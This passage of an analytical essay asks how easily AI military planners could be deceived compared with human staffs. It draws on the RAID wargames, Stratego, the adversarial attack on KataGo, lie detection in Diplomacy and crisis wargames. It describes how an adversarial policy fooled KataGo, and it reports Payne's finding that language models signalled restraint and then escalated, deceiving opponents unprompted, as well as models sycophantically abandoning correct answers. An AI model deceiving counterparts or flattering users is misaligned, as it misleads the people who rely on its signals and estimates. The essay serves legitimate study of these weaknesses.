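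Both sides also had complete information. Blue always knew the position, strength and movement of every Red team. Ownby and Kott, who described this as "much like a chess game", chose it partly to make things easier for immature software. Red therefore could not hide or fake a team, and Blue could be wrong only about what the teams meant to do. Even so, both RAID and the staff missed more than half of the feints.

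The battle results weakly favour RAID. It did better than the staff in 11 of 18 paired runs, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 24 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, a difference with a significance of 81 per cent, below the usual threshold of 95. The Blue commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the scores are a fair test of the software's plans but do not show whether officers would spot and reject a bad one.

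RAID's clearest advantage was in forecasting movement. On average, the staff's forecasts of Red teams' positions were off by about twice as many metres as RAID's. In some games RAID predicted the movements of 19 of the 20 teams to within one building. Participants said that a single dramatic event did not stop the software from keeping track of every team.

RAID also estimated each enemy team's mood from its behaviour, and it identified demoralised teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff did. In one game it labelled a team on Blue's flank "cowardly". The commander left that flank unreinforced, and the team never attacked. But the experimenters had told certain Red players to act out an emotion, so RAID was identifying a performance rather than real fear. Feigning weakness before an attack is an old ruse, and a team that used it would have looked the same to RAID until it moved.

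### When Red could hide

In the later wargames, Blue no longer had complete information. It started with accurate reports on about 20 to 25 per cent of the Red force and learned the rest from what its soldiers and sensors could see. Red used concealment, ambushes, infiltration and civilian spies. The Blue commander had a staff of four in half of the games and only RAID in the other half, with RAID receiving the same information as the staff would have.

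Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, compare the resulting estimates of where Red was. They draw a circle around every position that the software or the staff had marked on the map, then enlarge all the circles together until half of the real Red positions lie inside one. The radius at that point is the error.

| Measure | What Blue knew about Red | RAID | Human staff |
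|---|---|---|---|
| Feints identified, out of nine | everything except intentions | 4 | 3 |
| Average battle score, second experiment of 2005 | everything except intentions | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| Error that 60% of estimates stayed within | about 20–25% at the start | 76 m | 115 m |
| Estimates with an error of 50 m or less | about 20–25% at the start | 33.9% | 9.6% |

RAID was clearly better at finding hidden teams. This result is more useful than the one about feints, because the enemy was now trying to stay out of sight. Both sets of estimates improved as the battles went on.

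The measure misses the kind of error that mattered most in 1944, though. As Kott and Milks acknowledge, it ignores the half of the enemy that the estimate locates worst, so a planner could place ten teams almost perfectly, have no idea where the other ten were, and get an excellent score. It also doesn't penalise imaginary units. If a staff adds five nonexistent teams to its map, the five extra circles can only help to cover the real positions. On this measure, the 30 or so phantom divisions that Foreign Armies West believed in would not have lowered the department's score, and any that happened to lie near a real division would have improved it.

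The later results also omit the number of deceptions that RAID recognised, although recognising deceptions was the stated aim of the programme's second phase. A low location error shows that Red's concealment did not work very well against the software, but not whether RAID detected that Red was trying to mislead it.

Kott and Milks compared RAID with people instead of simply measuring its errors, because the size of an error depends on the deceiver as well as the system. Software that does well against a clumsy enemy may do badly against a clever one. If a human staff faces the same enemy, the comparison should stay roughly the same whoever the enemy is, provided, they explain, that the software and the staff never produce very different estimates from the same deceptive evidence. That assumption was reasonable for their purpose, but it takes for granted much of what one would want to know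 here. A deceiver who studied the software and found a trick that worked on it but not on a human staff would make the assumption false. The Red players had no chance to find such a trick, because they never knew when they were fighting the machine. RAID's results therefore concern deception designed for people or for no particular target.

### Why the staff did worse

Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, blame the staff's larger errors mainly on cognitive biases. Staff members often decided that Red was following a pattern they had learned earlier, then discounted evidence against it. This produced gross errors against an opponent who kept changing his methods. Staffs that conferred more also tended to produce less accurate estimates. Kott and colleagues attribute this to discussion using up attention, but confused staffs may have had more to discuss.

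A second DARPA programme from the same period, on command in units with many sensors, found similar faults. Commanders correctly assessed the available information only about 60 per cent of the time, and the quality of their displays seems to have made them overconfident. Kott and colleagues describe seven episodes of collaboration in one experiment, of which three improved the commander's understanding, two distracted him, and two reinforced a mistaken belief.

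The humans in the comparison performed poorly, as real staffs probably do, so a machine could outperform them and still be easy to deceive. *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy’s) Mind* (2008), an article by Alexander Kott, the programme's manager, quotes a retired colonel who had commanded the opposing force at the US Army's National Training Center. He said visiting units could "rarely predict" his positions or intentions.

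The accounts also differ somewhat on how large RAID's advantage was. Kott's article calls its predictions comparable with the staff's and occasionally significantly better, while the 2015 chapter says its average error was significantly lower. Kott is an author of all these accounts, so an independent evaluation would be worth more. In August 2007, soldiers used RAID in a live exercise at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and a company commander consulted it from his vehicle. Kott's article reports encouraging feedback from the soldiers but no accuracy figures.

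An operation like Fortitude differs from these battles in more than size. A RAID battle lasted about two hours, too short for a source to earn trust with true reports before passing on a lie. Red had no double agents sending messages to Blue and no false radio network for Blue to overhear. The design also let a user enter the hidden enemy's total strength. In 1944, a false estimate of that total was the most successful part of the deception. If a staff that believed in 80 divisions had entered that figure, a program of this kind would have looked for places to put the 30 that did not exist.

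### Stratego, where the pieces are hidden

Board games permit thousands of trials, and Stratego is a board game about concealment. Each player arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent can't see a piece's rank until it fights, so a player can advance a weak piece as though it were strong.

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the board game Stratego by playing against itself and aimed for an equilibrium strategy. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that it won 84 per cent of its games against expert human players on the Gravon website. It also learned to bluff. In one game it used a scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a strong enemy piece as if the scout were its highest-ranking piece. The human player sent his spy, the one piece that can capture the highest-ranking piece by attacking it, and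 lost the spy to the scout.

DeepNash was still not clearly better than the best human players, but a second program, Ataraxos, was. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota et al., 2025), Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful tournament player in the game's history, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for earlier attempts.

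These results show that machines can cope with bluffing. A program that has trained against every kind of bluff it can generate does not need to guess whether a particular opponent is honest. It plays so that the opponent's honesty matters less, as the defender in the Calais and Normandy game did by guarding each site with the right frequency.

But Stratego fixes in advance most of what a strategic deceiver would want to falsify. Both players know that they start with the same 40 pieces, so neither can invent a division, and each revealed piece narrows what the others could be. When two pieces fight, the players see their true ranks, so some of the evidence is certain. A general staff starts without these certainties and would have to compile the list of enemy units itself, partly from reports that the enemy supplied. For a Fortitude-scale operation, Stratego results are encouraging only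 about the part of the problem that remains once the staff has the list right.

### Go, where nothing is hidden

In Go, both players see the whole board, and programs have beaten the best humans since 2016, so an ordinary player would seem very unlikely to fool one.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although amateurs could beat the attacking program. It won by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

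The method was simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without help from a computer and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. It requires some skill at Go, but Pelrine would have had no chance against such a program in a normal game.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They used a version of KataGo that had trained on examples of the trick, put another version through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a new attacker trained specifically against it.

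The attack on KataGo was closer to reflexive control than to lying, because the attacker sent no false message but chose moves that led KataGo, by its own evaluation, to do what the attacker wanted. The researchers found the weakness in the part of the program that judges how good a position is, and millions of games of excellent play had not exposed it. Even a very long record of good advice from an AI planner therefore doesn't rule out that an enemy could create a situation in which its advice is terrible.

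How far the result carries over to a military campaign depends on how much the attacker can practice. The attacking program played an enormous number of games against a copy of its target and received immediate feedback on whether each attempt had worked, whereas the Allies had only one attempt at Normandy. An enemy that lacked either a copy of the planner or a good simulation of the war could not search for the planner's weak points in this way.

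### Do language models believe too much or too little?

Fortitude worked largely through written reports, so an AI planner that reads such reports needs some ability to judge whether a source is lying. People are poor at this. Across many experiments in which half the statements were lies, they were right about 54 per cent of the time on average and tended to believe what they heard.

Language models have done no better overall, and their bias depends on the setting. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, ran 12 experiments with more than 19,000 simulated judges. When the material came from interrogations, the models labelled most statements as lies, so they were right about roughly 86 per cent of the lies but only about 20 per cent of the true statements. With equal numbers of each, that is an accuracy of about 53 per cent. When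 people were talking about their friends, the models tended to judge the statements true, as humans do.

This can be reconciled with the news-report experiments by Metales and colleagues, in which models readily accepted false claims but had not been asked to look for a liar. A model's level of suspicion seems to depend partly on its task. A planner asked to summarise reports labelled "intelligence" might therefore accept too many of them, while the same model told to find enemy deception might reject accurate ones. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments tested military intelligence.

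A study of the board game Diplomacy comes closer to the strategic problem. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and promise each other support, then reveal their orders simultaneously and discover who lied. As in RAID's first experiments, every unit is visible and only intentions are secret.

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of detecting lies in this game. The first gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, the text of a message, a summary of the board and a forecast of the sender's real orders, then asked whether the message was deceptive. The model flagged many true messages as lies. The second method also took into account what each player stood to gain, and the messages it flagged were much more often actual lies.

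False alarms matter more when lies are rare. In the 12 games from which the researchers drew their training messages and first test set, players marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or about one in 21. If a detector caught 80 per cent of lies and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of true messages, then among 1,000 messages with 80 lies it would raise 64 correct alarms and 184 false ones, and a staff that received such warnings would soon stop reading them.

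The better method relied on Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta that can estimate how good a set of moves is for each player. Suppose that player $j$ asks player $i$ to make the move $\hat a_i$ and promises to make the move $\hat a_j$ in return. Without the message $i$ would have played $a_i$, and $j$ may secretly intend $a_j$. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the values to the two players, there are three signs of a trick:

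$$\text{Bait} = u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j) - u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)$$

$$\text{Switch} = u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)$$

$$\text{Edge} = u_j(\hat a_i,a_j) - u_j(a_i,a_j)$$

Wongkamjan and colleagues used a small neural network to estimate the chance that a message was a lie from its wording and three numbers, called bait, switch and edge. Bait is what the target would gain by going along if the promise were true, and switch is what the target would lose if it were false. Edge is what the deceiver gains when the target goes along.

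The same calculation works for the Calais and Normandy game, in which an undefended Calais is worth 2 to the attacker and an undefended Normandy is worth 1. This assumes the defender was going to guard Calais anyway.

| Attacker's message | Where he really lands | Bait | Switch | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We are landing in Normandy" | Calais | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "We are landing at Calais" | Normandy | 0 | 1 | 0 |

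The first lie sets off all three signs because, to act on it, the defender would have to change his plan in a way that suits the attacker. The second, Fortitude's lie, encourages the defender to keep doing what he was already doing. Bait and edge are both zero, because the defender has nothing new to gain by believing the lie and the attacker appears to gain nothing by sending it. A detector built to notice offers that are too good to be true is therefore weakest against a deceiver who follows Magruder's principle.

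This limit applies to these three measures, not to machines in general. A planner could instead calculate what the enemy would gain if the planner failed to revise its assessment later, when the landing craft were already in Normandy. But it would need a way to recognise that this calculation was worth making, and a reliable estimate of the value of each outcome. Cicero can provide such estimates for a Diplomacy board with 34 supply centres, but nobody can do so for a continent.

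### Models in crisis games

Wargames with language models have mostly studied how aggressive the models are, not how easily an enemy can deceive them. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and gave the same decisions to OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. The models and the experts chose broadly similar responses, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

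When the models simulated a discussion among team members, the imaginary officers agreed with one another far too easily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what it did. A planner that can't represent a pacifist and a sociopath differently would have trouble working out what a particular enemy commander intended, or why he might be bluffing. These findings may not hold for the models available in 2026, which are much more capable.

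Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match.

The models often announced restraint and then escalated. They had not been told to deceive, and their written reasoning discussed what the other side would believe. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had said it would do while the stakes were low, then went further than it had signalled once the crisis became serious, as Sobel's theory of credibility predicts for a patient deceiver. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games.

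Payne's study is better evidence about machines as deceivers than as targets. It shows that current models can represent an opponent's beliefs and act on them, which a planner would have to do before it could suspect a phantom army. But each model in these games interpreted only one stream of signals from one opponent. It did not have to decide whether four agents, a radio network and a set of aerial photographs all came from the same office. No humans played the same roles, so the study cannot show whether a person would have trusted Claude's early signals for a longer or shorter time than the opposing models did.

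No public test seems to have subjected a 2026 frontier model to sustained deception through several channels. A useful test would run for weeks of simulated time and give a human staff the same reports, as RAID did. The deceivers would need to know which target they faced and have time to study it, so that they could design a deception story for a machine. The scoring would need to cover the estimate of the enemy's total strength and the orders that followed from it, because a planner can locate every real unit correctly and still hold back reserves for an army that doesn't exist. Armed forces may already have run such tests and kept them secret, since a published weakness would help an enemy.

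## What makes an AI planner easier to deceive than a human staff?

Without tests of that kind, the case that AI planners are easy to deceive rests mostly on argument. Much of that argument comes from three essays by American officers, each about a different kind of system.

Sam Tangredi (2021), a retired Navy captain, argues in *Sun Tzu Versus AI* that armed forces are adapting a technology that companies built for honest data. A shop's software treats clicks on tennis rackets as a sign that the customer wants one, so people who never play can change the advertisements they see by clicking on rackets. The software would be worthless if every customer did this, and an enemy in war constantly supplies misleading data. Before the Pentagon buys a system, Tangredi wants to know whether its data will be available in a contested area, whether it is still useful when some data are missing or false,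 and whether its designers can make it anticipate deception.

His premise is too broad, because spam filters and banks' fraud detectors are also commercial AI, and people try to fool them every day. These systems cope because they get quick and plentiful feedback. Customers report false charges, for example, and the bank can add them to its training data. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes a more defensible version of the argument, that commercial AI benefits from institutional conditions that war may not provide. For example, a staff waiting for an invasion may get feedback only once, when the enemy lands.

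In *Leveraging Multi-Domain Military Deception to Expose the Enemy in 2035* (2021), the army officer Stephan Pikner writes about software that proposes targets. He wants decoy units to look real to several kinds of sensor at once, including searches of social media. The enemy would then switch on radars and bring missile launchers out of hiding to strike the decoys, revealing the positions of both the radars and the launchers. This kind of deception succeeds once the launchers move, so it is weaker evidence about a planner that decides where to position an army for a whole summer.

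In *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, Askew and Salinas come closest to the subject of staff estimates. Besides Normandy, they describe Hannibal's victory over Rome in 216 BC. The Romans could see almost all of his army. He put his weaker troops in the centre, the Romans attacked there as he expected, and his stronger troops closed in from the sides. Better sensors would not have helped the Romans, because they saw his army accurately but misjudged why he had arranged it that way.

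None of the three essays reports an experiment. Their arguments and those of more recent writers suggest seven possible weaknesses in AI planners, some of which are just as common in human staffs.

### Expectations from doctrine and exercises

An AI planner usually learns the enemy's habits from the enemy's field manuals, past exercises, and simulations based on both. The enemy wrote the manuals and ran the exercises, so he can make a good guess at the planner's prior. He can then follow Magruder's principle by appearing to use his usual method while preparing something else.

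Suppose the enemy's main attack follows the railway in 900 of 1,000 simulated campaigns and crosses the marshes in the other 100. The planner therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the railway. It then receives three independent signs of preparations in the marshes, each twice as likely if the attack is coming that way. These divide the odds by eight, to 9 to 8, which still favours the railway. The deceiver only has to hide enough in the marshes to keep the planner from receiving a fourth sign.

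Jacob Simpson, writing for the Australian defence site The Forge (2020), says this is hard to avoid because nobody has data on future wars. Designers have to simulate them, and the simulations reflect what the designers already believe about the enemy. Pikner adds that rivals collect training data by watching each other's forces in peacetime. An army that looks different in exercises than it will in war therefore affects what the other side's software learns. Both points are plausible, but neither writer gives an example of either happening to a planner in service.

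Simpson also gives a good reply, that a planner that keeps learning during the war will correct itself, so the advantage won't last. That correction would help in a long war, but it would have been less useful to Army Group Centre in 1944, which lost most of its divisions in the weeks after the forecast proved wrong. Another reply is that armies usually do what they have trained to do. A planner with no expectations would be harder to mislead in this way but would make more mistakes against an enemy who followed his own manual.

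Human staffs have the same weakness. Small Wars Journal uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how deception exploits confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Saddam Hussein expected the main attack to come straight into Kuwait, with a landing from the sea. The coalition kept marines offshore to reinforce that expectation and sent two corps through the desert to the west. Coalition planners had to infer Saddam's expectations from his behaviour, whereas an enemy with the same commercial model as an AI planner, or a similar simulation, could measure the AI's expectations. This is the main reason to think that an AI planner would be more vulnerable than a human staff to this kind of deception.

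### Few wars and fewer known deceptions

Machine learning needs examples, but Probasco and colleagues point out that the events a military planner is supposed to predict are rare. Uprisings, for instance, number in the hundreds at most. Known strategic deceptions are even rarer, and undiscovered ones are recorded as honest behaviour.

If ten of the 1,000 campaigns in a training set involved strategic deception, a program that labels every campaign honest is right 99 per cent of the time. Training that rewards average accuracy will therefore do little to improve it. Designers can give the ten cases more weight, but the program may then memorise them. It might learn that deceptions involve a famous general and inflatable tanks. This is overfitting, or learning the accidental features of examples instead of what they have in common. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*,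 an article from the US Marine Corps University, lists it among the risks of using AI in staff planning.

Programs can generate some of the missing examples themselves. The Stratego programs practised against an enormous number of bluffs, though only those that the rules of Stratego allow. Language models have a different advantage, because their training text includes a great deal about Fortitude and other famous deceptions, probably more than most officers have read. But histories of Fortitude identify Patton's army as fictitious, so learning from them is not much like reading the radio intercepts of May 1944, when analysts had to work that out for themselves.

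Officers also lack examples. Few have fought a large war against an equal, and Tangredi argues that Americans stopped taking strategic deception seriously after 1991 because none of their opponents could deceive their sensors. But people have a lifetime of experience with bluffs and excuses. Probasco and colleagues think that traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable than AI where observations are scarce, because analysts understand the context better. That seems right for a program trained only on battle data, but less certain for the best language models of 2026, which can also reason by analogy. Nobody has published a comparison of analysts and these models on this kind of problem.

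### What sensors can't measure

Pikner argues that machine learning relies more on easily quantified data than human analysis does, whereas people can put ambiguous evidence in context. Radars can count vehicles and transmitters, but no instrument measures whether a government is willing to risk war or a general is bluffing. If the planner works from the counts alone, a deceiver only has to make them fit the false story.

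Organisations can make this mistake without a machine. In the most familiar example, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units had reason to exaggerate the number, and even an accurate one would not have shown how long North Vietnam was prepared to keep fighting. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* uses this "body count" to argue that mathematical models cannot capture the uncertainty of war.

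Tangredi wants the Pentagon to spend at least as much on sensors as on AI. In his tennis example, a camera at the court would show that the supposed player never turns up. Extra sensors help when the enemy can't easily fake what they detect. Pikner partly agrees, since he expects it to become almost impossible to hide a force from many kinds of sensor at once. If a unit turns off its radios, the enemy may still detect its heat or find its contracts with local suppliers, and good software could infer the rest. He still recommends masking real units in a crisis, but also using decoy units to draw attention away from them.

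This weakness applies much less to language models, which can read speeches, diplomatic reports and biographies. In Payne's crisis games, models wrote at length about what the other leader believed. Nor is an understanding of personality always a protection. The Germans judged Patton's character fairly well, and that is what made him a good decoy. A program that knew nothing about generals and only counted landing craft would have ignored him. (The Allies had dummy landing craft as well, so it might have been wrong anyway.)

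### Confidence in unfamiliar situations

A program that has never encountered a situation like the present one ought to be less sure of its answer, but many programs aren't. A typical classifier gives each possible answer $k$ a score, $z_k$, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model scores an attack at 4, an exercise at 2 and a withdrawal at 1, and uses the softmax formula to convert these scores into probabilities. The probability of an attack is then about 84 per cent. Now suppose the enemy does something unlike any training example, with far more activity of every kind, and all three scores double. The probability of an attack rises to 98 per cent. Because the formula divides all the probability among the listed answers, the model can become more confident in one of them even when none is correct.

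Such failures are well documented outside war. Probasco and colleagues recall that models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine, warned in 2022 that a new system can beat older technology in straightforward tests while its failures in later use stay hidden. KataGo's blind spot in Go was one such hidden failure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) that image classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence, and that operators generally still have no tool to warn them when this is likely.

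Engineers can partly protect a planner by training several networks separately and treating disagreement among them as a warning, or by adding a program that measures how far a new case is from the training data. These measures would help against an enemy who followed Askew and Salinas's advice to present AI systems with unexpected data, but much less against a deception like Fortitude. The radio traffic of Patton's army group looked as much as possible like that of an ordinary army group, so there would have been nothing unfamiliar to detect. Askew and Salinas also advise reinforcing what the enemy expects, and a planner well protected against unexpected data could still be deceived this way.

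People are often overconfident too, but they sometimes notice that a situation makes no sense. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used many more. A programmer could have written that reasoning into a machine as a rule, although people often cite Petrov's decision as something a machine couldn't have done. But the programmer would have had to think of the rule before the alarm, while Petrov could work it out that night.

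### First reports and the commander's opinion

A language model that reads intelligence as it arrives usually writes summaries along the way, and each summary becomes part of what the model reads next. If the early reports were false, later reports have to outweigh both them and the model's own summaries of them to correct the error.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compares how language models perform when they receive a task all at once and when they receive it over several messages. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the information was spread over several messages. The models tended to make assumptions early, attempt a full answer too soon, and then rely on that answer. The tasks were ones such as writing code and solving maths problems, not estimating an enemy's plans, but the process is similar, so a deceiver who can get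 a false story to the planner first would benefit.

Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. This is partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged three models' answers to maths and medical questions. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in 58 per cent of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15 per cent of all cases the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Probasco and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a model invents a justification that fits what the user expects but differs from how it reached its answer. Research they cite found that such explanations made people more likely to accept bad recommendations.

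A deceiver can influence an AI planner by deceiving only the commander who uses it. Suppose a general thinks a landing at Calais is 60 per cent likely and says so when he asks the planner for an estimate. The planner also predicts Calais. The general treats this as a second opinion with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises his own estimate to 82 per cent. But if the planner would have predicted Calais for anyone who seemed to favour it, the correct ratio is 1, and he should have stayed at 60 per cent.

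Developers have been trying to reduce sycophancy for several years, with setbacks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. That August, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5* that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how a model would respond to a general. The studies by Laban and Fanous used models that are now more than a year old, so their percentages probably overstate the problem in the best current systems.

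People have this weakness too. Their early impressions are hard to dislodge, and junior officers have stronger reasons than any program to agree with a general. A headquarters can also test software for the problem by giving the planner the reports in a different order or leaving out the commander's opinion. If the estimate changes, something is wrong. The headquarters can't run the same test on an officer who has already heard what the general thinks.

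### One model in many headquarters

If ten headquarters hear the same deception story and each has a 30 per cent chance of believing it, on average three will believe it. How far the actual number is likely to differ from three depends on whether they judge the story separately.

| | Ten separate judgements | One shared model and data |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters that believe the story, on average | 3 | 3 |
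| Chance that six or more believe it | about 5% | 30% |
| Chance that all ten believe it | about 6 in a million | 30% |

If ten planners judge the story separately, at least one will almost certainly doubt it and say so. If all ten use one model with the same data and instructions, there is a 30 per cent chance that none will. A theatre commander who sees ten matching estimates may also mistake them for ten separate confirmations, which repeats the double-counting error.

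American forces are moving in this direction. By early 2026 every combatant command, the top level of US operational headquarters, had Maven licences, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. An intelligence official told Defense One (2026) that dozens if not thousands of data sources now go directly to operators as well as analysts, in a picture updated every 15 minutes. The outlet describes these streams as shaping everyone's decisions at once, and the official said the challenge was knowing whether to trust them.

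Using models from several suppliers may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies.

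A shared system also has advantages. Once someone finds an error, one correction can fix it everywhere, and headquarters that disagree about where the enemy is will struggle to fight together. In practice, each headquarters has different local reports, so their estimates won't be identical. Human staffs also shared errors long before they shared software. In 1944, the German headquarters in the west all took their count of Allied divisions from Foreign Armies West, so the phantom divisions in that count reached all of them.

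This is also the best basis for the claim that centralised commands are the easiest to deceive. Askew and Salinas don't compare centralised commands with others, but Normandy suggests why centralisation might help a deceiver. Hitler kept control of important armoured reserves himself, so the Allies could hold them in place by misleading one man. When generals can act on their own judgement, the deceiver has more people to convince.

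The usual modern examples are China and Russia, and the evidence on China is mixed. NDU Press (2025) counted 40 articles on AI in military decision-making in the Chinese army's newspaper in 2023, which shows a lot of interest. But *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the army also trains its people to recognise when their own machines are wrong. New America suggests that authoritarian armed forces now have the advantage in a "deception gap" with democratic ones. That advantage is in deceiving others, though practice at this may make a force harder to deceive. Formal centralisation may also matter less than it used to. If an army delegates every decision to its local commanders but gives them all the same estimate, a deceiver who corrupts that estimate can mislead all of them.

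### Less time to check

A deception story has to survive only until the target acts on it. If true reports that contradict it arrive at random, one every two days on average, the probability that none has arrived after $t$ days is

$$P(\text{no contradiction}) = e^{-t/2}$$

A staff that takes three days to decide has a 22 per cent chance of hearing nothing against the story before it decides. If it takes 12 hours, the chance is 78 per cent. These figures rest on invented rates, but American air forces do need 72 hours to plan a day's sorties, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that AI could shorten this. They also report that in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This leaves far fewer people who might notice something odd.

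Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that recommendations are difficult to verify independently under time pressure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that a system like Maven makes checking easier in theory, because the reports are all in one place, but they worry that officers will assume the system "already cross-checks everything" and stop checking reports themselves. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, warns that people may pay less attention when they only monitor displays. These worries are reasonable, but none of the three publications measures how many false reports get through as a result.

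Speed also helps a deceived planner recover, since a planner that can produce a plan in minutes can replace it just as quickly when better information arrives. This only works if the first order can be undone, for example by turning around an armoured division that has been on the road for an hour, and not if a missile has already been launched.

For an operation on the scale of Fortitude, speed is probably the least important of the seven weaknesses. The Germans had nearly seven weeks after D-Day to reconsider and still kept troops at Calais. More time helps only if it brings in evidence from a channel that the enemy doesn't control. A hurried human staff has the same weakness, and Soviet and Russian writers recommended rushing an opponent long before anyone had an AI planner.

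### Which planners have which weaknesses

The three kinds of planner described earlier are not equally exposed, and newer technology has helped with some of the weaknesses more than others.

| Weakness | Planners most affected | Effect of newer systems |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations from doctrine and exercises | all three kinds | little change, because designers still have to supply a picture of the enemy |
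| Few examples of war and deception | reinforcement learning | better in games with fixed rules |
| Reliance on measurable data | game-model search, reinforcement learning | much reduced in planners that use language models |
| Confidence in unfamiliar situations | reinforcement learning, language models, image classifiers | partial remedies, but no reliable warning |
| Anchoring and agreement with the user | language models | agreement reduced, by OpenAI's account |
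| Same model in many headquarters | all three kinds | worse as armed forces adopt common platforms |
| Less time to check | all three kinds | worse as planning gets faster |

A planner that searches a game model is the least affected by the confidence problem, because it works from written rules and doesn't have to recognise a situation from past examples. But if the rules leave something out, the planner will be wrong without showing any doubt, like the defender who never guarded Brittany.

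Systems that combine several kinds of software can have the weaknesses of each, and sometimes a new one created by the combination. Simpson notes that an inaccuracy at one stage of such a system carries over into every later stage. Suppose a classifier finds 12 shapes in a satellite image and gives each a 70 per cent chance of being a tank, so that on average about eight are tanks. If the language model receives only "12 tanks", nothing in its input shows that about four of them are probably something else. Human staffs also lose caveats as an estimate moves up the chain of command. In software, designers can prevent this by passing the percentages along with the labels, provided that the percentages are accurate.

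## What makes an AI planner harder to deceive?

AI planners are good at checking evidence, which human staffs have rarely had enough people to do thoroughly. For example, comparing each of Garbo's 500 messages to Madrid with every other takes 124,750 comparisons. An officer who spent a minute on each would need about a year of full-time work, while software could finish overnight. The weaknesses of AI planners mostly concern what they expect beforehand and how people use their answers.

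Even a casual check would have exposed some of Garbo's early reports. In 1941, while living in Lisbon and pretending to write from Britain, he told the Germans that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. His controllers let it pass, but a current language model has enough general knowledge to question it. By 1944, British officers kept careful files to keep his reports consistent, so comparing them with one another would probably have revealed little. It is more useful to compare a channel the enemy controls with one the enemy doesn't.

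### Radio traffic but no supply trains

Suppose an AI planner puts the odds at 9 to 1 that an army group it knows from radio intercepts is real. Satellites watching for a month would see supply trains behind a real army group 95 per cent of the time. They would see them behind a fictitious one 20 per cent of the time, since the deceiver might run some empty trains for show. If no trains appear, the likelihood ratio is

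$$\frac{0.05}{0.80} = \frac{1}{16}$$

and the odds fall to 9 to 16, a probability of 36 per cent.

This works only if the planner knows that somebody looked. If there was only an even chance that a satellite could see the railway, the lack of a report is much weaker evidence, and the odds fall only to about 5 to 1. The planner therefore needs a record of what each sensor covered as well as what it saw.

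Software can also keep track of an explanation that a human staff would drop. Few officers would go on discussing the possibility that an army is a phantom if they thought it 1 per cent likely, but a program can store that figure and update it. After four independent signs, each four times as likely if the army is a phantom as if it is real, the probability rises to 72 per cent.

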